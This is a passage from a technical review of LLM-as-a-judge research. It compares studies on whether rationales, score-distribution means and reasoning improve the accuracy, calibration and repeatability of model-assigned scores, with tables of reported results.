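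Asking for an explanation made almost no difference. The average rating fell by 0.10 points for StableBeluga-13B, the best judge, and changed by 0.05 or less for the others. The Kendall correlations with human ratings of individual stories also stayed nearly the same for all four judges. They were already low with the first prompt, at 0.25 for StableBeluga-13B and 0.18 for GPT-3.5.

The one possible benefit was in ranking the systems that wrote the stories. Beluga's average correlation with human ratings rose from about 0.70 to 0.78, but with only about ten systems, that means about two more pairs were in the right order. The other three judges showed little change.

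Asking for an explanation therefore helped GPT-3.5 a great deal in one study and not at all in the other. The stories may have been too hard for it to judge with or without an explanation. The basic prompt for the stories also did not restrict the model to writing only a score, so the lack of gain there is consistent with the words "scores ONLY" having lowered the correlations on SummEval.

The more detailed prompts didn't help much either. Adding the level descriptions lowered the correlations both for individual stories and for the ranking of systems. Adding the human-written story lowered the correlations for individual stories but seemed to improve the ranking slightly.

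### Reasoning when the rubric is already detailed

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found level descriptions much more useful. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on BiGGen-Bench, which has a rubric and a reference answer for each request. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, either directly or after writing detailed feedback, and the researchers also tried removing the criteria, the reference answer or both. The table gives the correlations with human scores, for a single answer at temperature 0 and for the mean of five sampled answers.

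| What the prompt contained | Direct, one answer | Feedback first, one answer | Direct, mean of five | Feedback first, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Writing feedback before the score made no difference when the prompt included the criteria. It helped when the criteria were missing, and helped most when the reference answer was missing too. The judge then had to infer what a good response would contain, and writing the feedback helped it do so. Lin found a similar pattern with examination answers, where reasoning effort mattered more when the judge wasn't given the official answer.

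A research report rarely has a reference answer, but a developer can write criteria for it, so the second row is the closest match. On these figures, the developer would gain more from averaging several direct scores than from asking for feedback. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging direct scores partly because they are cheap. The feedback was longer than one sentence, and if detailed feedback adds nothing, a one-sentence rationale is unlikely to help.

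The criteria don't need to be long. GPT-4o's scores correlated best with human scores when the rubric described only levels 1 and 5, though describing every level worked almost as well. This gives some support to describing only a few levels of a ten-level scale, as CALM and Petri do.

BiGGen-Bench may make this kind of rubric look better than it would elsewhere, because the benchmark's criteria are specific to each request. "Coherence" in a general rubric for reports leaves much more for the judge to work out, even with a description of each level. A written reason might still help there, but the table doesn't cover that case.

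### Models trained to justify their scores

Training a model to write reasons, unlike prompting it for them, changes its weights, and it can improve the scoring even when the reason follows the score. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small model, T5-large, on student essays from ASAP with separate scores for traits such as content and organisation. Llama-3.1-70B was given the human score for each trait and wrote a one-sentence rationale for it. The small model then learned to produce both the score and the rationale, one trait at a time.

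| What the model learned to write | Average weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.664 |
| Rationale, then score | 0.682 |
| Score, then rationale | 0.711 |

Do and colleagues explain the gain much as Chiang and Lee do, proposing that the model learns to pick scores it can justify. Training also allows a simpler explanation. Learning to write the rationale changes the same weights that produce the score, so the model may become better at detecting faults in an essay. This can happen without the model anticipating the rationale when it scores, so the result offers little support for Chiang and Lee's account of a model that is only prompted.

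The training method may also have put the reason-first version at a disadvantage. That version learned from rationales written to fit the correct score, which made them very reliable, but when scoring new essays it had to rely on its own, which could be wrong. A large judge not trained on such rationales would not have this problem, so the advantage of score-first here is weak evidence about which order to use in a prompt.

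The gain over other methods was small. An earlier system based on the same kind of model had already reached 0.700 by giving all the trait scores in one sequence, without rationales. When Do and colleagues had their model write all the scores and rationales in one answer, kappa fell to 0.454 in a limited test. They suggest that the later predictions become less tied to the essay. A model with 770 million parameters is much more likely to have this problem than a current judge, but the result is still a reason to check the effect of adding a separate sentence for every dimension.

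*When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained model on criteria it had not seen before. The researchers used 500 argumentative essays by American students, scored from 0 to 4 on six critical thinking skills. They gave GPT-4.1 the human score for each skill and had it write one or two sentences to justify the score. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a justification and a score, or a score alone, and tested it on new essays and skills. Macro F1 measures how well the model identifies each level, with rare levels counting as much as common ones.

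| Level descriptions in the prompt | Justification | Exact agreement | Macro F1 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22.6% | 0.158 | 0.019 |
| No | Yes | 28.4% | 0.220 | 0.007 |
| Yes | No | 36.2% | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Yes | Yes | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |

Justifications improved exact agreement and F1 with or without the level descriptions. Alpha, which accounts for the distance between scores, improved only with the descriptions. Without them, alpha stayed near zero even when the model wrote justifications, so its scores agreed with the human ones hardly better than chance.

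A much stronger model showed the small model, through the justifications, how features of an essay relate to its score. A prompted judge gets no such information when asked for a reason, so this result need not conflict with the finding that feedback adds nothing when GPT-4o has clear criteria. The evidence is fairly thin. The test covered about 600 scores from 100 essays, so the gain in exact agreement with level descriptions is about 22 scores, and the paper reports no significance test for this comparison.

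### What the rationales contain

A rationale can also help a reader check the score if it refers to something in the text. Chhun and colleagues had three crowd workers examine each of 100 explanations that Beluga wrote when its prompt included the level descriptions. The grammar was almost always correct, and only 11% of the explanations were incoherent. But 20% contained superfluous text, 13% did not follow the level descriptions, and 31% made claims without pointing to anything in the story.

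Chhun and colleagues suspect that the ratings may reflect the general quality of the writing, whichever quality the prompt named, even though the explanations used different words for each quality, such as "twist" for surprise and "emotional connection" for empathy. With this prompt, Beluga gave no explanation for 40% of its ratings, although the prompt asked for one. Beluga is a small model from 2023, and current judges follow such instructions far better, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

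Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared the content of models' rationales with a person's. Seven models and a certified examiner used a 0-to-6 scale to score emails that 30 American college students had written in Chinese. The researchers converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were.

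The models' rationales were scattered for texts with low scores and tightly clustered for texts that scored 5 or 6. This makes sense, because weak texts fail in many ways, while praise for good ones tends to cover the same points. One-sentence rationales may therefore be less useful at the top of a scale. If a judge writes nearly the same sentence about a good report and a very good one, the sentence gives it no basis for scoring them differently. The sample is small, though. The examiner's scores averaged 3.73 with a standard deviation of 1.11, so only a few texts can have been at either end, and the plots include only cases where the model and the examiner gave the same score.

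Hua and colleagues' own figures contradict their conclusion that a model's rationale is consistently closer to the examiner's when the two give the same score. The table shows the average similarity between the embeddings of the two rationales, where 1 would mean that the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Judge | Same score as the examiner | One point apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
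| GPT-4 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.451 | 0.581 (one text) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.597 | 0.610 |

For six of the seven models, the rationales were more similar when the scores differed by a point. Similarity was lower when the scores differed by two points for the four models with such cases, but each had only two to four. Embeddings also mainly capture what a rationale is about, so two sentences about grammar can have similar embeddings even if one describes minor errors and the other serious ones.

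In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), the length and tone of ChatGPT's explanations correlated weakly with its own scores and even more weakly with those of human graders. A confident or favourable explanation is therefore poor evidence that a person would have scored the essay highly.

A reason can be correct without establishing how much it should affect the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar examination answer that omitted a section of the law. One human examiner called that section decisive and gave the answer 1.0. GPT-5.4 Pro noted the same omission and gave it 5.5. Two other examiners gave it 7.0 and 8.0, and one of them commented that the section was implicit in the answer.

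## What a brief explanation does to the judge's probabilities over scores

GPT-5.4 Pro and the Thai bar examiners noticed the same omission but disagreed about how many marks to deduct for it. A judge can be similarly uncertain about a single text, in which case it spreads its probability over several neighbouring scores but prints only one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) read these probabilities directly in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They found that a brief explanation before the score removes much of the spread, which often makes the judge worse at telling which of two texts is better.

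### Two reports with the same printed score

The mode is the most likely score, which a judge prints at temperature 0. The alternative is the mean of the score distribution, Σ k × P(k) over all scores k.

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two reports:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Report B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 | 7.4 |

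Both reports get a 7, so a developer who sees only the printed scores will treat them as equal. But an 8 is nine times as likely as a 6 for report B and only one and a half times as likely for report A, a difference that the means preserve.

Now suppose the judge has to write a sentence first, and for both reports it writes that the argument is sound but the examples are thin. That sentence fits a score of 7, so the probabilities might become 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 for both reports, which makes both means 7.0. If a small difference remained, with means of 6.99 and 7.01, the order would still be right, but a trivial change to the prompt could reverse it.

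Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread disappears because the judge commits itself to one of several explanations it could have written. Report A's judge might open with a criticism 20% of the time, a mixed remark 50% of the time and praise 30% of the time, and these might lead almost certainly to a 6, a 7 and an 8. Each run would then look very confident, and the doubt would show up only as differences between runs. In general,

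total variance = average variance after a given explanation + variance between the mean scores that different explanations lead to

Wang and colleagues had the judge always choose the most likely next word in its explanation, so they measured the score distribution after only one explanation per text. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers, each with a newly sampled explanation, which would have restored some of the lost spread. This may partly explain why reason-first scoring did better in Chiang and Lee's study.

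### How much the distribution narrowed

The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024. They scored 2,985 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. Each pair had a known winner. In the setting closest to the format this report covers, the judge scored each answer separately, giving it one overall score from 1 to 9 so that every score was a single digit. The judge gave the score either alone or after a brief explanation.

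To compare settings, the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original scale. A judge that puts 90% of its probability on 7 and 10% on 8 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so with an explanation, the mean usually added little information beyond the most likely score. Llama-3.1-8B's distribution narrowed less, from 0.101 to 0.060. The explanation reduced the spread for both judges in every setting the researchers measured.

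### Accuracy with the mode and the mean

The table gives the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four parts, when they scored each answer separately. The answer with the higher score counted as the judge's choice, and a tie earned half a point.

| Judge | Mode, explanation | Mode, no explanation | Mean, explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
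| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

With the mean, all four judges did better without the explanation, but GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points while the small models gained 6.6 to 10.6. The researchers also had the judges score both answers in one prompt. Across the two scoring formats, four judges and five sets of answers (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench), the mean did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases, 24 of them with the small models. When GPT-4o scored answers separately, the explanation helped on three of the five sets.

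The explanation mattered much less when the judge's score was the mode of its probabilities, which is what most users see. Leaving out the explanation raised the four judges' average accuracy on RewardBench by 1.4 points with the mode, compared with 6.5 points with the mean. With the mode, GPT-4o did slightly better with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%), mainly because its accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.7% to 95.8%. Its accuracy on the harder chat examples fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

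On this evidence, a developer who reads only the scores a strong judge prints has little reason to drop the explanation. For GPT-4o, switching from the mode to the mean had a larger effect than the explanation did, adding 2.3 points with an explanation and 4.0 without. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the distribution usually beat the most likely score, but the best scoring range varied with the judge and the dataset.

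Explanations were more useful when the judge picked the better of two answers without scoring them. With averaged probabilities, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. Prometheus got 69.7% with an explanation and 48.8% without, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o did better without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) but worse on MT-Bench (85.9% against 87.3%). Wang and colleagues think small models find comparing two texts so hard that reasoning helps them more than the lost spread in their probabilities hurts. Scoring both texts in one prompt mostly removed the need for an explanation, perhaps because giving each a score already breaks the comparison into steps.

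The researchers tried only one way of prompting for explanations in each setting, so a different prompt might do less harm. They also measured only how often the judge picked the better answer, not how harshly it scored.

### Why the mean wins

The mean's advantage over the mode comes almost entirely from ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer on 72% of those pairs. Since a tie counts as half a correct answer, the mean gains 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points of the 4.0-point gap. The same calculation for Llama, with 35% ties and 69% accuracy on them, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

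On a finer scale with 99 levels, GPT-4o's modes tied slightly more often (20%) and their accuracy fell to 81.7%, probably because judges give round numbers disproportionately often. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number on the same scale produced ties for only 3% of pairs and was right 86.5% of the time, so a developer can still report whole numbers.

Another variant lowers the mean when the judge assigns some probability to much worse scores. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which is like a standard deviation but counts only scores below the mean. Reports A and B would get about 6.6 and 7.0, so the gap between them would grow from 0.3 to almost 0.4. Accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points and fell slightly in one of four comparisons.

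Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) make the case against the mode more formally in *TrustJudge*. They prove that two distributions can have the same mode but different means, as those for reports A and B do. Different distributions can also have the same mean. A judge certain of a 7 and a judge split evenly between 6 and 8 both have a mean of 7, although the second is far less sure.

They then measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its choice when it compares them directly. Equal scores count as a conflict if the direct comparison has a winner. For Llama-3.1-70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% with printed scores on a five-point scale and 14.9% with the mean on a 100-point scale. Using the mean on the five-point scale lowered the rate to 17.1%, and the finer scale alone seems to have lowered it to 17.9%.

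The gain in accuracy was much smaller. The new method's score was closer than GPT-4o's printed score to a human-reviewed reference score in 50.3% of cases on the five-point scale and 55.6% on the 100-point scale. Much of the improvement in consistency therefore comes from fewer ties, and only a little from more accurate scores. The formula in the *TrustJudge* paper for converting between scales is also worth checking before implementing the method, because it turns 100 out of 100 into about 4.04 out of 5. This keeps the texts in the same order but affects comparisons with human scores.

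### Narrow distributions and compressed scores

A score distribution is narrow when the judge puts most of its probability for one text on a few neighboring scores, whereas compression means that its scores differ little between texts. Either can occur without the other. A judge that puts all its probability on 2 for one report, 5 for another and 9 for a third has no spread within any text but uses most of the scale. If it instead gave every report the same broad distribution from 4 to 10, compression would be complete despite the wide spread within each text.

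So narrowing the judge's distribution doesn't necessarily compress the scores. If an explanation moves all the probability to the mode, it acts like rounding. This erases the difference between means of 7.1 and 7.4, but widens the difference between 7.4 and 7.6 by turning them into 7 and 8. At the ends of the scale, narrowing can even spread the scores out, because using the mean pulls extreme scores inwards a little. A judge that gives an excellent report a 10 with probability 0.6, a 9 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.1 has a mean of 9.5, and the mean can reach 10 only if all the probability is on 10.

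Wang and colleagues didn't report how widely the scores differed between texts, so their results can't show whether explanations also compressed the scores. In the study by Son and colleagues, all the judges wrote a detailed analysis before scoring mathematics solutions. Some used much of the scale while others gave scores clustered near 10, so writing an analysis first evidently doesn't force a judge into either pattern.

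### Arguments for one side

An explanation can also move the whole distribution up or down. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 answers to commonsense questions, half of them correct. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after seeing one argument, both or neither.

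The table gives results for questions about social situations. The first three columns of figures show the change in the average rating, and the last two show how much higher correct answers scored than wrong ones.

| Raters | Argument for | Argument against | Both | Gap, no argument | Gap, both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.10 | −0.94 | −0.35 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI models | +0.57 | −1.22 | −0.22 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
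| Other models | +0.62 | −0.77 | −0.05 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

General-knowledge questions gave similar results. The same answers received both kinds of argument, so the quality of the answers can't explain why ratings rose with one kind and fell with the other. Arguments against correct answers lowered ratings especially sharply, by 1.7 points on average for the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, one of those models, may have favoured its own writing, but ratings from other developers' models also moved in the direction of the argument.

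With arguments both for and against an answer, the models' average score stayed about the same, but the gap between correct and wrong answers nearly halved because correct answers lost points and wrong answers gained them. Palta and colleagues suggest that the argument for an answer discourages very low ratings and the argument against it discourages very high ones.

When a judge writes its own rationale, whether that rationale is favourable or critical usually depends on the text, so it should mislead the judge less often than an argument written for an assigned side. But nearly every long report has something to praise and something to criticise, and a one-sentence rationale has room for only one main point. If the prompt steers the judge towards faults, as Chen and colleagues' prompt did, that point will usually be a criticism.

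### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many developers can't use the mean because their provider doesn't return the probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 no Claude model returned them, and that OpenAI's reasoning models provided neither the probabilities nor a temperature setting when reasoning was on. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Developers can always get them from open-weight models they run locally.

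A written explanation also makes the score's probabilities harder to extract, because it may contain other digits. The software in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) first looks for a digit after "Score:", then for one near the words "score" or "rating", and finally takes the last valid digit in the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers gave any score not among them a probability of 0.00001.

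Even when a judge's probabilities are available, they may contain little information. GPT-4.1-mini checked facts and gave yes-or-no verdicts in JSON, and on public benchmarks it assigned its verdict a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. Qi and colleagues link this to the JSON format. But the judge also wrote a step-by-step analysis before each verdict, which may have caused much of the narrowing, as the explanations did for GPT-4o. On some of the company's own tasks, the same model's probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones very well, so they are worth testing before a developer discards them.

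A developer who can't see the probabilities but can set the temperature can sample several answers and average the scores. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this with ten answers at temperature 1, but ten answers would put reports A and B in the right order only about 85% of the time.

Asking the judge how confident it is takes less compute. Hsiao had models give a true-or-false verdict on a text's quality with a confidence from 0 to 100, warned them that they had been overconfident in the past, and told them to argue for both verdicts before deciding. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this lowered the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 8.9% to 3.8%. The confidence scores also spread more evenly over the scale. This is consistent with the compression that two-sided arguments caused in the plausibility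 ratings, because overconfident scores crowd at the ends of the scale and moving them towards the middle makes the distribution more even.

Hsiao concludes that stated confidence now works better than token probabilities on OpenAI's newer models. This conclusion rests mainly on how much agreement with experts drops on more subjective qualities. A judge that agreed equally badly on all qualities would score perfectly on that measure. Agreement with experts also improved from one GPT generation to the next, which is better evidence. Older models lost accuracy with the longer prompt. The method would need further testing on 1-to-10 scores, where a judge has to express doubt between neighbouring levels instead of between true and false.

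Developers who have the probabilities and also want an explanation can have the judge give the score first. For report B, the explanation would then justify the 7, even though an 8 was nearly as likely. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having the judge write a separate rationale for each of several possible scores, which would show the reader what made more than one score likely.

### Judges that reason at length

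Putting the score first helps less with a model that reasons privately before it answers, because the reasoning may already have settled the score.

*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) shows that this happens in some models and not in others. The paper tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about images and used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well uncertainty in the final answer identified mistakes. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the AUC was 0.492, so once the model had finished reasoning, the answer's probabilities were no better than chance at identifying mistakes. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking it was 0.716. Uncertainty measured during the reasoning did better for both models, at 0.647 and 0.759, but users can't measure it if the provider hides the reasoning.

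A reasoning model's score distribution can still be worth using. *TrustJudge* compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The reasoning version's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons 58.8% of the time, against 29.7% for the original, but taking the mean of its score distribution on a 100-point scale lowered its rate to 49.3%. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. The two models differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on the scores.

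Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a fairer test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this with a small Qwen 3 model and found that reasoning made it more resistant to every bias tested, including favoring answers in a particular position and being distracted by irrelevant details. Long reasoning may therefore improve a judge's choices even if it makes the final probabilities less informative.

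## Whether a stated reason makes scores repeatable

When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, its score probabilities became more concentrated within each run. But the judge may write a different explanation on the next run and concentrate its probabilities just as strongly on another score. Scoring the same texts several times in each format would show whether a reason makes scores more repeatable.

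Yamauchi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, scoring each response five times, with and without having the model write detailed feedback first. They used BiGGen-Bench and EvalBiasBench, a set of instruction-following tasks with both correct and biased answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the five scores, where 1 means each response got the same score every time.

| What the prompt contained | BiGGen-Bench, score only | BiGGen-Bench, feedback first | EvalBiasBench, score only | EvalBiasBench, feedback first |
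|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
| Criteria only | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Reference answer only | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.856 | 0.839 |
| Neither | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.650 | 0.811 |

When the judge had both criteria and a reference answer, feedback made almost no difference. A developer scoring reports usually has only criteria. With criteria alone, feedback hardly changed repeatability on BiGGen-Bench but improved it greatly on EvalBiasBench. People wrote the criteria for BiGGen-Bench, while GPT-4o wrote those for EvalBiasBench, and GPT-4o's criteria may have left the judge more to work out. A general rubric for reports may also leave more to work out, so giving a reason might make those scores more repeatable too.

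Written feedback doesn't guarantee steady scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score chatbot responses ten times each on 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales. The prompts were based on the Prometheus template, which calls for feedback before the score. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score for that response.

Judges that repeat their scores can still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Qwen's scores agreed better with human scores. On writing tasks, neither judge's correlation with human scores was above 0.16.

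### Testing consistency without human scores

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used tests that are harder than repeating the same prompt and need no human ratings. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 judges compare every pair of answers to a question, choosing a winner or declaring a tie. Each judge saw each of a question's 15 pairs twice, with the order of the answers swapped. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two verdicts conflict.

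The second measure is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It is meant to detect preferences that can't form a ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In practice, it adds little to the first measure. Every conflicting pair needs at least one change, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability of 0.250 on the harder questions already implies at least 3.75 changes per question, and the measured figure was 4.08.

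In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality, as reports from several competent systems would be. Inputs in the hard set averaged about 1,900 tokens. Instability ranged from 7% to 28% on the easy set and from 25% to 57% on the hard set. Human graders' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people.

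Randomness accounts for little of the judges' instability. When Feng and colleagues repeated identical comparisons 20 times, at least 97% of the verdicts matched the most common one. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 left Qwen3-4B's instability on the hard set at about 38%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows even more clearly that a judge can be consistent across runs without being robust. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs, yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the order was swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent across runs (0.977) but changed only 3.5% of its verdicts when the order was swapped.

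The order of two answers can't affect a judge that scores one report at a time. A more relevant test for such a judge is whether its scores agree with the choices it makes when comparing two answers directly. Feng and colleagues had each judge score every answer twice and averaged the two scores. The answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison in 46% to 78% of the easy pairs and 20% to 42% of the hard ones, depending on the judge.

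Ties probably explain why the rates on the hard set are below 50%, the rate at which two coin flips would match. Answers of similar quality will often get equal scores, and equal scores can't match a choice of winner. If a judge's scores tie on half the pairs and match its choices on 70% of the rest, the overall rate is 35%.

The more consistent of the 13 judges also tended to be more accurate. On 599 questions with known answers, the Spearman correlation between the ranking violations and the error rate was 0.88. But the judges ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to do better on both. A prompt that makes one judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. A judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself, but it would be wrong whenever one answer was better.

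### Removing the explanation

In the main experiment, the judges explained each comparison before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the experiment with nearly the same prompt, but told the judges to give only the verdict. On the easy set, instability rose for ten of the 13 judges, with the largest rise, from 22% to 36%, for Llama-3.1-8B. The scores also matched the choices less often for nine of the 13. Results on the hard set were more mixed.

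| Judge, hard set | Conflicting verdicts, explanation | Conflicting verdicts, none | Scores match choices, explanation | Scores match choices, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% | 32.5% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 26.6% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.1% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
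| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% | 28.8% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% | 41.7% | 40.5% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 41.7% | 33.8% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.5% | 40.3% | 31.5% |

Without the explanation, seven judges contradicted themselves more often and six less often. Over ten identical runs, the instability of the two judges tested had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.26 percentage points. The changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-4B are about that small, so they are negligible.

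Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while some of the best do as well or better without it. The four largest increases in instability all came from small or cheap models, which fits this conclusion. But GPT-4o-mini, also a cheap model, improved by 8.5 points, and Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the open models, hardly changed. A developer therefore can't predict the effect from a model's general ability.

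Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also reason before they answer, so the new prompt removed only the explanation the user sees. Their results changed little, which suggests that the visible explanation added little to that reasoning, but the test doesn't show whether they need the reasoning itself. The verdicts of gpt-oss-120b were more consistent at high reasoning effort than at low.

Agreement between scores and choices improved for nine of the 13 judges on the hard set, though the average rose only from 33.5% to 34.0%. The paper includes the prompts for the comparisons but not for the scores, so it is unclear whether the explanations were removed from scoring too. If they were, some of the gains could come from fewer ties, because explanations tend to concentrate a judge's probability on one score, which makes ties more likely.

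Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs, which reduced instability by 16.1%. A developer's own rubric also keeps the criteria constant. This fits the BiGGen-Bench result, where writing feedback made scores more repeatable only when the criteria were missing.

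### Small changes to the prompt

A judge may repeat its scores perfectly until somebody corrects a typo in the prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests for this with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. It fits the graded response model, a relative of the Rasch model:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k))))

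Here θ is the quality of the text, which is the same for all four versions of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply the scores change with quality, and its own thresholds β(k). A text of quality β(k) has an even chance of scoring k or higher.

The study has two measures of a judge's own consistency and two that compare the judge with people. The first consistency measure is prompt consistency, C_V. For each of the four versions of the prompt, the researchers group the texts by score and calculate how much θ varies within the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of the four results divided by their mean, and the researchers accept values below 0.1. The second consistency measure is marginal reliability, ρ, the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't due to uncertainty in the estimates.

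Seven judges scored replies from Topical-Chat on five qualities, first with detailed instructions and then with the same instructions plus step-by-step reasoning. The table gives averages over the five qualities.

| Judge | C_V, instructions only | C_V, with reasoning | ρ, instructions only | ρ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
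| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The researchers' conclusion that reasoning made the judges steadier across wordings is true only of some judges. Of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, C_V fell in 12 and rose in 22. Much of the improvement came from the detailed instructions, which lowered GPT-4o's average C_V from 0.23 to 0.12. Reasoning then lowered it only to 0.11. The results do support the researchers' other conclusion, that reasoning barely improved the judges' ability to tell good texts from bad. The average ρ rose only from 0.71 to 0.73, and for groundedness, whether a reply uses the fact it was given, ρ fell for six of the seven judges.

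Reasoning made scores from GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick steadier, but it made scores from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B less steady. In Feng and colleagues' comparisons, by contrast, Qwen3-30B's judgments depended on its explanation more than any other judge's did. The tasks differ, and each C_V comes from only four versions of a prompt, so neither pattern is a safe basis for choosing a format.

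C_V would also stay the same if a new wording lowered every score by one point, because the same texts would still be grouped together. A developer can check whether an edit has made the judge harsher by comparing the average scores directly.

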